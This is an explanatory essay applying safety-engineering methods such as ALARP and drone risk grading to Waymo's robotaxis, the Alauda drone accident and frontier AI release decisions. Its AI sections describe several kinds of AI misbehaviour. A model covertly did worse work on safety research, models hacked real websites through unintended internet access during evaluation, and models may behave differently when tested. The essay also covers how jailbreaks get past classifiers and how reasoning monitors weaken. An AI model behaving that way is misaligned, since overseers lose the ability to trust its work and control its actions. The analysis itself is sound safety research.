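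*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and some car manufacturers and suppliers for using the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when crashes are few. This matters less for RAND's figures than for smaller samples, because Kalra and Paddock use the approximation when they expect more than 30 events, and the 11 billion miles would include about 99 deaths.

Neither objection changes the main conclusion that test driving alone can't show a low death rate before launch. Kalra and Paddock were more hopeful about showing low rates of injuries and crashes, which are frequent enough to measure if the cars are much safer than people.

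### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo has since come close to the first of those distances. By June 2026 its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. About three crashes caused death or serious injury, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had.

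Chance is unlikely to explain these differences. With 182 crashes, the margin of error on the rate is about 15%. The rate of serious crashes is less certain because there were only three, but even at the 95% upper bound of about eight, they would be 86% rarer than for human drivers. Deaths alone are harder to judge. The distance driven is almost the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that calculation requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries.

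The result also depends on the human benchmark. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would still be large, at 74%. The company adjusts for the areas where its taxis drive most, but not for the time of day, because it lacks the data. Its comparison includes almost no driving in snow.

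Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the US reached a similar conclusion from crash reports for 2021 to 2024. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The result varied from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies because publishing mileage is optional and only Waymo does it.

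Together, these studies provide strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause less harm than average human drivers on the city streets where they operate. The studies provide much less evidence about freeways, which Waymo's human benchmark leaves out.

### The freeway ban

*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had opened freeways to its cars in five of its 13 operating areas, including Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides during a recall over how the cars detected construction zones. In June, it told the federal regulator that its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. It resumed freeway rides later that year.

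Despite the fix, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. The restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in other states too.

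The cars failed to detect that they had left the ODD. Freeways were within the permitted domain, but the cars should not have entered a closed stretch. Road crews move closures from night to night, so a map can't list them all and the car has to recognise the cones and signs. Three cars entering the same closure suggests a systematic failure.

Waymo said that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It could also point to its low crash rate. But the DMV had good reasons to act before anyone was hurt. A car travelling at freeway speed could easily kill a road worker, the incursions had continued after a recall, and the company's published comparison didn't cover freeways. Incursions are also more common than injuries, so a regulator that counts incursions can detect a problem much sooner.

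Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports no timetable. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect evidence while a person is ready to intervene. If its cars met 300 varied closures and the specialists never had to intervene, the 3/*n* rule would support a claim of at most one incursion per 100 closures. Whether that rate is good enough depends on how many closures the fleet meets, since at 10,000 a year it would allow up to 100 incursions.

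### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its designers intend one of its features to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The transport secretary applies the test with the help of a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

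The government published a draft of the principles on 17 June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), and accepted comments until 9 September. It plans to lay the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). The draft has ten principles, the first of which is to obey traffic laws and the Highway Code. Officials will also use the principles to assess authorised fleets every year, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

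Most of the draft concerns behaviour rather than crash rates. A ministerial statement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, lists the draft's themes as control of the vehicle, response to hazards, traffic rules, interaction with other road users and adaptability to road conditions. This is sensible for a new car that has driven few miles, because an assessor can check whether it slows down near a school but would need millions of miles of driving to measure its injury rate.

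The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving. The government calls it a higher standard than the average driver's in *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). But it is hard to express as a number, because nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover. Waymo has the same difficulty with an unimpaired, attentive driver. It can simulate how such a driver would respond to a conflict, but can't readily calculate the driver's crash rate.

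RAND's figures give a rough idea of the gap between careful and average drivers. Alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal American crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If those crashes didn't overlap and a careful driver would have avoided them all, the careful driver's death rate would be about half the average. A car 30% safer than average would then fail the British test. Developers would also need about twice as many miles without a death, roughly 590 million, to show that a car passed.

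### Whether a benchmark replaces ALARP

A self-driving car can be safer than a careful driver and still not meet ALARP. Suppose 100,000 self-driving cars each travel 10,000 miles a year and together cause 2.5 deaths a year, half as many as careful drivers would. A £40 sensor would prevent a quarter of those deaths over the cars' ten-year life. Fitting it to every car would cost £4 million and prevent 6.25 deaths, a benefit valued at £12.5 million even without a disproportion factor. ALARP would require the sensor, but a manufacturer that only had to match a careful driver could leave it out.

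Conversely, if a car causes twice as many deaths as careful drivers but every possible improvement would be extremely expensive, its maker might argue that the risk is ALARP. The benchmark would still keep that car off the road.

The benchmark and ALARP therefore work best together, with the benchmark as an upper limit on risk and ALARP applied below it, as in HSE's three regions. By contrast, under the railways' common safety method, a company that meets the numerical target for some electronic failures need not reduce the risk further. That is reasonable when the target is one failure in a billion hours, because little risk remains. But careful human drivers still kill people, so a company whose self-driving cars match them should still make cheap improvements.

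In law, the benchmark probably supplements ALARP for a company that runs driverless taxis, because the company's work affects its passengers and other road users. The 1974 Act is less useful for private self-driving cars, because someone who takes one to the beach isn't at work. For those cars, the pressure for further improvement would have to come from the principles and the annual assessments.

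### Grading drone flights by their surroundings

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) regulates higher-risk drone flights one operation at a time, so the location is part of the approval. In April 2025 it adopted a British version of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators.

The operator first puts the flight in a ground risk class, based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and then rates the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. Precautions can lower both ratings, which together set one of six levels of rigour, from I to VI. For example, in airspace where other aircraft almost never fly, a final ground risk class of 3 leads to level II and a class of 6 leads to level V. At higher levels, the operator has to meet more safety objectives and provide stronger evidence that it has met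 them. The operator's own declaration may be enough for the least demanding objectives, but an independent party has to check the most demanding ones.

The levels resemble the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, but they depend heavily on where the drone flies. Each corresponds roughly to a rate of losing control, from one in ten flight hours at level I to one in a million at level VI. By the 3/*n* rule, an operator would need about 300 flight hours without a loss of control to support the level II rate, and 300,000 to support the level V rate. Moving the flight from a town to open country can therefore reduce the required hours enough for testing to provide the evidence, without any change to the drone.

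SORA also covers the land and airspace next to the planned flight. If a drone over an empty field could stray into a crowd, the operator needs stronger evidence that it will stay over the field. An accident in 2019 showed why operators need to consider these neighbouring areas.

### The Alauda Airspeeder

On 4 July 2019 Alauda, an Australian company, demonstrated a 95-kilogram unmanned aircraft called the Airspeeder Mk II at Goodwood Aerodrome in West Sussex. The remote pilot lost control and used a "kill switch", which had no effect. The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet and entered controlled airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran out, it fell into a crop field about 40 metres from occupied houses and 700 metres outside its permitted area. Nobody was hurt.

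The Air Accidents Investigation Branch found in *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* that Alauda hadn't designed, built or tested the aircraft to any recognisable standards, and that several statements in the company's safety case were untrue. The CAA had assessed the safety case, asked for some changes and approved the flights without meeting the operator or inspecting the aircraft.

Alauda's safety case listed 16 hazards that could have catastrophic results and gave each a precaution that reduced the risk to a level the CAA accepted. But those precautions relied on the aircraft's own systems working, and the CAA's guidance didn't require anyone to examine the systems in detail. As with a risk matrix, the assessed risk depended on what the operator claimed about each precaution.

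The guidance also didn't explain how to draw a safe operating area. Suppose a drone heads for the boundary at 30 metres a second, 100 metres above the ground. If the pilot takes three seconds to cut the power, the drone covers 90 metres. Ignoring air resistance, it then falls for about 4.5 seconds and travels another 135 metres, so the empty zone around the flying area needs to be at least 225 metres wide.

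A boundary based on such a calculation would not have contained the Airspeeder, because its power stayed on. The boundary was only as reliable as the kill switch, which was the aircraft's only safety system. The switch needed a radio signal to work, and the AAIB thought it probably failed because it lost that signal. If a switch like this fails one time in ten, then in a tenth of the flights that go out of control, only the battery limits how far the aircraft can fly.

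A safer design cuts the power when the signal disappears, so losing the radio link triggers the fallback instead of disabling it. In 2021 the CAA replied that it would accept only systems that fail safe or activate when the link is lost. However, a brief loss of signal can then bring down a healthy drone. The design works only over areas where a falling drone won't hurt anyone, so the operator still needs to choose the area carefully.

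The AAIB made 15 recommendations, including that the CAA require a detailed evaluation whenever an operator relies on onboard systems to control a serious risk. The CAA hired staff with airworthiness experience and introduced a ten-step method for finding hazards and failures. In December 2022 it said that SORA would meet the recommendation in the longer term. It expected to complete the work in the first half of 2024 but did not finish until 2025.

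The AAIB also wanted operators that rely on a radio link for safety to submit surveys of radio interference for review. The CAA only advised operators to keep the records, which the AAIB judged "Not Adequate" because the CAA still didn't have to check the surveys before a flight. Checking matters because any method that grades risk from an operator's description fails if the description is false. SORA reduces this problem by requiring independent checks for the riskiest flights, but someone still has to inspect the aircraft. The AAIB found the Airspeeder so poorly built that a short inspection might have been enough to stop the flight.

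### What a restriction costs

A restriction also prevents people from using the machine where it might do good. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, keeping them off a road leaves its users at greater risk. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) uses a computer model to examine how policymakers should weigh small risks soon after launch against larger gains later. Kalra told a newspaper that introducing the cars when they were just better than average, rather than waiting until they were nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives, perhaps half a million (Said, 2017, *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*).

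That is a strong argument against demanding perfection, but only where the cars are better than average. Waymo's published comparison doesn't show whether this is true on freeways, so, as with the grounded Chinooks, it is unclear whether the ban prevents more injuries than it causes.

An early accident can also delay later safety gains. After incidents in one state, Waymo withdrew from freeways in every state. A developer that hopes to save lives through early use therefore has its own reason not to expand too quickly.

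### Widening in stages

The operator can avoid choosing between a ban and full access by allowing a small amount of use in new conditions. If a fraction *f* of a fleet's miles are in those conditions, its overall injury-crash rate is

(1 − *f*) × *r*₀ + *f* × *r*₁

where *r*₀ is the rate in familiar conditions and *r*₁ the rate in new ones. Take Waymo's 0.67 crashes per million miles as *r*₀, and suppose an operator wants to add snow. After 100,000 supervised miles in snow without an injury crash, the 95% bound on *r*₁ is 30 per million. If snow makes up 5% of the miles, the overall rate is at most about 2.1, still below the human rate of 3.77. After a million such miles, the bound on *r*₁ falls to 3, and the operator could drive half its miles in snow with an overall rate of at most about 1.8.

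The operator must also consider the risk in the new conditions separately from the average. In the first stage, people near a car in the snow might face eight times the risk they would face from a human driver. The operator should keep a trained driver in the car or limit its speed until there is better evidence about its safety in snow.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock recommended that governments take a similar approach, with pilot studies, scheduled safety reviews and rules that change as evidence arrives. Britain launched a pilot scheme in May 2026 to gather evidence from real operations under controlled conditions, according to Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles*.

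Keeping to the stages is difficult because a company loses fares while it is barred from a road, and a government that wants a new industry may be impatient too. Each month without an incident then looks like a reason to expand, even if the cars have rarely met the conditions that worried the regulator. Waymo had already paused its freeway rides, changed its cars and resumed service once before the November incursions. Regulators can resist some of this pressure by agreeing with the company in advance how many closures, snowy miles or night flights it must handle before the next stage.

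## Applying these practices to frontier AI models

Developers of frontier AI models also set conditions in advance for moving to the next stage, but most of these conditions concern what a model can do rather than how safely it has behaved in use. For example, a developer might test whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If it could, the developer adds stronger safeguards before release or withholds the model. Otherwise, the developer may release it with ordinary precautions.

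### How developers justify a release

Developers call such a condition a capability threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares it with two alternatives. A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose "systemic risk". The amount of computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm directly, as HSE's limits do, but nobody can yet estimate those reliably for AI. Capability thresholds are a compromise. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, but they don't reflect how many people want to misuse a model, whether those people can get access to it or how well society could cope.

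*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that Meta uses capability thresholds as triggers for withholding a model or stopping its development, while Anthropic and OpenAI attach particular safeguards to each threshold.

A developer whose model crosses a threshold has to argue that its safeguards are good enough, and can do so in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts of a safety case: objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The simplest argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This argument stops working as models improve, and the case then has to rely on the safeguards.

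Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument of this kind over 186 pages. One part concerns misalignment, which roughly means that a model works towards something its developer would object to. Anthropic builds the argument from eight claims, stated in words. For example, it considers it "very unlikely" that there is severe misalignment that it doesn't know about and that shows up across many situations, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent the resulting catastrophe. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the risk is the probability of the misalignment, times the harm it would cause, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

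These words allow a very wide range of values for that product. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 1,000 and assume that safeguards prevent 80% of the harm, while another might take it to mean 1 in 20 and assume they prevent 55%. The second reader's estimate would be more than 100 times the first's. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents that involved its models.

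The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Companies that follow it must apply criteria for accepting risk and include a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin should allow for capabilities that improve after testing, tests that don't reveal everything a model can do, and safeguards that people get round. Companies must also give their reasons for going ahead. They may express the risk as a probability, a place on a risk matrix or a word such as "moderate". Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave out the margin.

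### Proposals to use ALARP, and doubts about it

Koessler and colleagues described in 2024 how other industries set two risk limits and require risks between them to be ALARP. They presented this as an option for AI and noted complaints that ALARP is vague, encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

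They also warned that a risk threshold gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. One remedy is to give each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, to a different assessor, so that nobody can steer the overall estimate. The drawback is that errors multiply. If five assessors each underestimate their stage by a factor of two, the overall estimate is 32 times too low.

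The most direct proposal to use ALARP is *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026) by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety and law at the University of York. They object that safety cases for frontier AI rely mostly on whether testers found anything wrong just before release. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, with testing as one step among many. They want AI developers to consider hazards from the choice of training data onwards, record what they did about each one, and have a "risk owner" accept whatever risk remains.

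Considering safety measures early suits ALARP because many of them are cheapest at that stage. Removing information about dangerous biology from the training data may be practicable before a training run but very expensive afterwards. Ziosi and colleagues report some evidence that filtering works for complex scientific knowledge, though not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

Ziosi and colleagues, writing in April 2026, list ALARP among established techniques without recommending or rejecting it for frontier AI models, but they doubt two of the tools usually used with it. They argue that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to quantify. They also argue that safety cases were developed for mature technology, can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. This second objection is harder to answer, because a developer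 who can't list the hazards can't argue that it has reduced them all. The objection to cost-benefit analysis matters less, since HSE treats such calculations as a last resort.

### Good practice without a standard

HSE could use IEC 61508 as a benchmark because engineers from many countries had agreed on it. Frontier AI has no such standard, so each company writes its own safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for promising to reduce risk to an acceptable level without any risk modelling to show that its safeguards would do so. Under its framework, the company also considers how much a model adds to what people can already get elsewhere, including from models that anyone can download, so the risk it accepts depends partly on what its least careful rival has released.

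Companies' practices are still useful to an inspector asking what more a developer could do. Anthropic screens conversations for help with biological weapons, which shows that this is practicable. A developer with an equally capable model would have to explain why it doesn't do the same. But HSE doesn't enforce a strict practice merely because a few firms have adopted it, so somebody has to decide which of the companies' practices are the minimum and which are exceptional.

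### Grading safeguards by severity

Feakins and colleagues see a parallel between safety integrity levels (SILs) and the levels that AI companies define, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Both require more work as the danger grows. But a SIL is based on how much the risk must be reduced, whereas an AI company's level is based on a model's capabilities and specifies a list of safeguards, so a developer can implement every safeguard without knowing how much risk remains.

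The boundaries between levels also cause problems. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The evaluator METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

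Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. If the estimate could be 20% too low, a developer that wants to act before the true figure reaches 2 should act when the estimate reaches 1.6. The EU code calls for this kind of margin. Cotra argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

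Better tests would help, but the most capable models are becoming too good for the existing ones to measure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to tell them apart. The grade then depends more on judgement at the point when it starts to matter most.

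### Restricting topics and users

The Army could reduce risk by flying Watchkeeper over the sea, and a taxi company can do so by keeping its cars off the motorway. A general-purpose model has no comparable boundary, because people use it for tasks as different as poetry and chemistry, and its abilities change with the instructions and tools they give it. A developer can still restrict which topics the model covers and who may use it.

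Anthropic did both on 9 November 2026, when it released one underlying model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to all users and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that when the safeguards flag a query to Fable, a less capable model usually answers it. Switching to the weaker model puts the system in a safe state, as pulling over does for a car. Anthropic also keeps conversations with Fable for 30 days by default to monitor them for safety.

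These restrictions reduce the risk even if nobody knows how many users would misuse the model. But the safeguards have to recognise a dangerous query, just as a car has to recognise fog, and people look for "jailbreaks", ways of wording a request that get past them. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic added a classifier, a program that screens conversations, after a jailbreak led to American export controls on an earlier version. According to the article, the classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases.

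Suppose 1% of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards succeed, independently of one another. Someone who tries 100 times then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the failures are systematic, the same wording works every time, and whoever finds it can share it. In both cases, noticing and stopping people who keep trying matters as much as the blocking rate.

Someone also has to check that the safeguard is running. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the classifiers for biological weapons were off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic has since downgraded its February verdict on this risk.

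A developer can measure the drawbacks of restrictions more easily than the benefits. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Fable's safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests and triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company cut biology blocks by about 85% two months later, while still barring topics such as virology and toxicology. If the safeguards had been blocking a million biology queries a month, the change would let 850,000 more through. If one in 100,000 of those came from somebody planning harm, eight or nine dangerous queries a month would get a full answer. Anthropic can sample blocked queries to estimate how many are harmless, but it can't easily find out whether the dangerous share is one in 100,000 or one in 100 million.

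Access can also widen quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class and limited it to a handful of organisations. Less than three months later, the company released a public version that was at least as capable, so the argument for releasing it depended almost entirely on new safeguards that had hardly been used.

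### Paying for confidence

Under Def Stan 00-56, a contractor decides how much evidence to gather partly by considering how much each gap in the evidence matters. Anthropic gathered some evidence of this kind in 2026. It already ran a "bug bounty", which pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. In February it set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as the bounty's hundreds of participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers since April.

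Matching the bounty shows that the system is good at searching, but it doesn't show how many jailbreaks both searches missed. Anthropic could estimate that number from the overlap, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the system found 40 jailbreaks and the bounty found 20, with 10 found by both. The system found half of the bounty's jailbreaks, so it probably found about half of all jailbreaks. That puts the total at about 80, of which 50 are known and 30 are not yet found. If both had found the same 19, the total would be about 42, with only one left to find. Some jailbreaks are probably hard for both searches to find, so the true total is likely to be higher. Still, the estimate would take little extra work once both searches were complete.

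It also matters when a developer obtains its evidence. The MoD ordered its Chinook Mk3s before it had secured access to their software. A company that announces a release date before testing its safeguards is in a similar position, because every further test then delays the release.

### Independent review and redactions

At Sizewell B, outside engineers examined the software, and a regulator could stop the operator from loading fuel. METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety arguments, but it can't stop a release.

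METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In February, the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company hadn't adequately supported this conclusion. METR came closer to agreeing with the August report. Its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), accepted that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

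The reviewers saw very different amounts of evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing. For the November reviews, METR had extensive private data and the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR used that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to disclose that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

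Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers, which is a serious concern because faster rivals might increase the risk. But outsiders then have to take METR's conclusion on trust. Nuclear inspectors also read material that the public never sees, and people accept this partly because the inspectors answer to Parliament and can refuse permission. METR's reviews would be more credible if somebody with similar powers read the unredacted versions.

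### A named person who accepts the risk

After the Nimrod crash, the MoD made named commanders accountable for risk to life. The risk owner that Feakins and colleagues propose would do the same job at an AI company, and would be especially useful for models that the company never releases. By August 2026, Anthropic's staff were heavily using Model 2, an unreleased system more capable than the company's best released model. Without a public release, there is no obvious point at which anyone has to justify the risk. Ziosi and colleagues write that outsiders know far less about how companies approve internal use than about how they approve releases, and that some researchers suspect proper controls are largely missing. Requiring one person to approve a new model before staff start using it would at least create a decision that others could examine.

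The military arrangement also depends on being able to refer a risk to someone more senior, ultimately the defence secretary. The head of an AI company can refer a risk only to the board, whose members may want the release just as much. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a high enough risk should go to a regulator with a veto.

An accountable person also needs a complete list of what they are accountable for. thezvi objects that Anthropic's analysis of misalignment covers deliberate harm by a model but leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes. Someone accountable only for deliberate harm could do that job well, and there could still be nobody responsible for a dangerous mistake.

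### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Railways can justify a new signalling system by showing that it resembles one with a good record in service. Anthropic similarly argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its new models, given its experience with earlier ones. It also acknowledges in its report that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A railway would have trouble persuading an assessor to accept a comparison like Anthropic's, because the earlier model may have been in use for only a few months and developers build its successor specifically to do things the earlier one couldn't.

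Repeated comparisons can also hide a gradual increase in risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies differ in whether they compare a new model with human performance, their own last model or a competitor's. If each of ten successive models raises the risk by 10%, no single increase looks alarming, but the tenth model carries 2.6 times the original risk. Railways reduce this problem by requiring that the older system used for comparison would still qualify for approval today, but nobody has settled what would qualify for AI models.

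### When test results mislead

Most safeguards for frontier models are too new to have a long track record, so developers rely on tests to show that they work. Tests of ordinary size can easily miss rare behaviour. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents, or about one in 47,000. A trial of 1,000 runs would have had a 2% chance of catching at least one. Anthropic didn't notice the incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records, which suggests that its monitoring could miss such behaviour too.

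A more basic problem is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Conventional software treats an input the same way whoever sends it, but an AI model can pick up clues that a situation is artificial. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests. By the 3/*n* rule, that supports a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 uses. Now suppose that in one real use out of 100 the model can tell it isn't being tested, and it misbehaves in half of those. It then fails once in 200 uses, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this. In its report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

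OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research. This matters for safety cases because developers now use models to help produce the evidence. Anthropic's August report includes a review by its own model, Claude, of the misalignment argument. According to thezvi, Claude raised a reasonable concern. Such reviews therefore have some value, but a model that shares the flaw under investigation is no more independent than a second copy of the same program.

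Developers also look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that models write as they work. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that these models were becoming harder to monitor. A safety case that depends on monitoring may therefore get weaker with each new model, even if the developer does everything as well as before. Both findings are reasons to put less weight on a clean test record than the arithmetic suggests, though neither shows that a released model is dangerous.

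### When one harm outweighs all the others

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer observe that the possible harm from most projects is bounded. A bridge collapse, for example, won't kill a billion people. Leading AI developers, by contrast, talk about outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Feakins and colleagues recognise that any chance of an existential catastrophe upsets an ordinary risk assessment, because the severity appears to be infinite. They think ALARP eases the problem, because a risk owner can stop once the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. But if the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount, so no cost is ever disproportionate and the developer can never stop.

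ALARP needs a finite figure. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, at £2 million each and a disproportion factor of 10, gives these limits:

| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected deaths prevented | Most the developer must spend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | £160 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | £160 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | £160,000 |

Nobody has evidence that could show which of these rows is right, yet the choice between them outweighs everything else in the calculation. Suppose the same model also creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a cyberattack that kills 100 people, which adds 0.1 expected deaths. Extinction would still account for more expected deaths unless its probability were below about 1 in 80 billion. The developer may know a good deal about cyberattacks, but how it divides its spending will depend mainly on the probability of extinction,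 which it knows least about.

### One release decision

ACARP can still settle part of a release decision. Suppose a developer wants to offer the public a model that has advanced knowledge of biology and is protected by a classifier. Its staff estimate a 1 in 5 chance that the classifier has a serious gap. With the gap, the model would create a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, or one expected death a year. Without the gap, there would be 0.01 expected deaths a year.

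Rebuilding the classifier would cost £10 million, including the cost of delay, and would remove 90% of the risk for the two years the model is in use. If the gap exists, rebuilding prevents 1.8 deaths, which justifies spending up to £36 million. If it doesn't, the limit is £360,000. Given the staff's current beliefs, the limit is about £7.5 million, so they don't have to rebuild.

They could instead pay for a thorough attempt to break the classifier, which would show whether the gap exists. There is a 1 in 5 chance that this leads them to spend £10 million on a measure worth £36 million, so the attempt is worth up to 0.2 × £26 million = £5.2 million. If it costs £2 million, they should pay for it before release. They could also give the full biology capabilities only to laboratories they have checked, as Anthropic does. The classifier would then matter much less, and a cheaper test might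 be enough.

The staff could argue about every one of these figures, but they can improve them. Biologists can judge how much help the model gives, and testers can measure how often the classifier fails.

ACARP is hard to apply to the question of whether a model behaves differently when nobody is testing it. Suppose a £5 million study has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw of this kind, and a free repair would then reduce the chance of extinction. If the repair reduces that chance by one in a million, the study is worth up to £160 million and the developer must pay for it, but if the reduction is one in a billion, the study is worth only £160,000. The study might also find nothing because the model behaves differently when tested, so nobody can say how much a clean result should add to confidence.

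If this gap in the evidence is intolerable, the developer has to confine the model to work where a hidden flaw could do little harm, or not release it at all. But ACARP doesn't determine whether the gap is intolerable. One team could decide that it is and hold the model back, while another could call it tolerable and go ahead on the grounds that no better test exists, and the evidence wouldn't show which team was wrong.

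### Fixed limits, a halt or a flexible duty

Supporters of fixed limits don't want to leave that choice to the developer. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for limits designed to prevent severe harm, based partly on whether a model increases a risk minimally or substantially over a suitable base case. Koessler and colleagues point out that setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

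This works only if the company does not change the limit. Anthropic reworded two of its thresholds in the August report. thezvi worries that the threshold for new biological weapons now covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts, and so leaves out other routes. He expects any leading developer to change a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has crossed. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen rules as evidence improves, but wants them to honour the rules even when they seem not to fit, because that is the purpose of a commitment.

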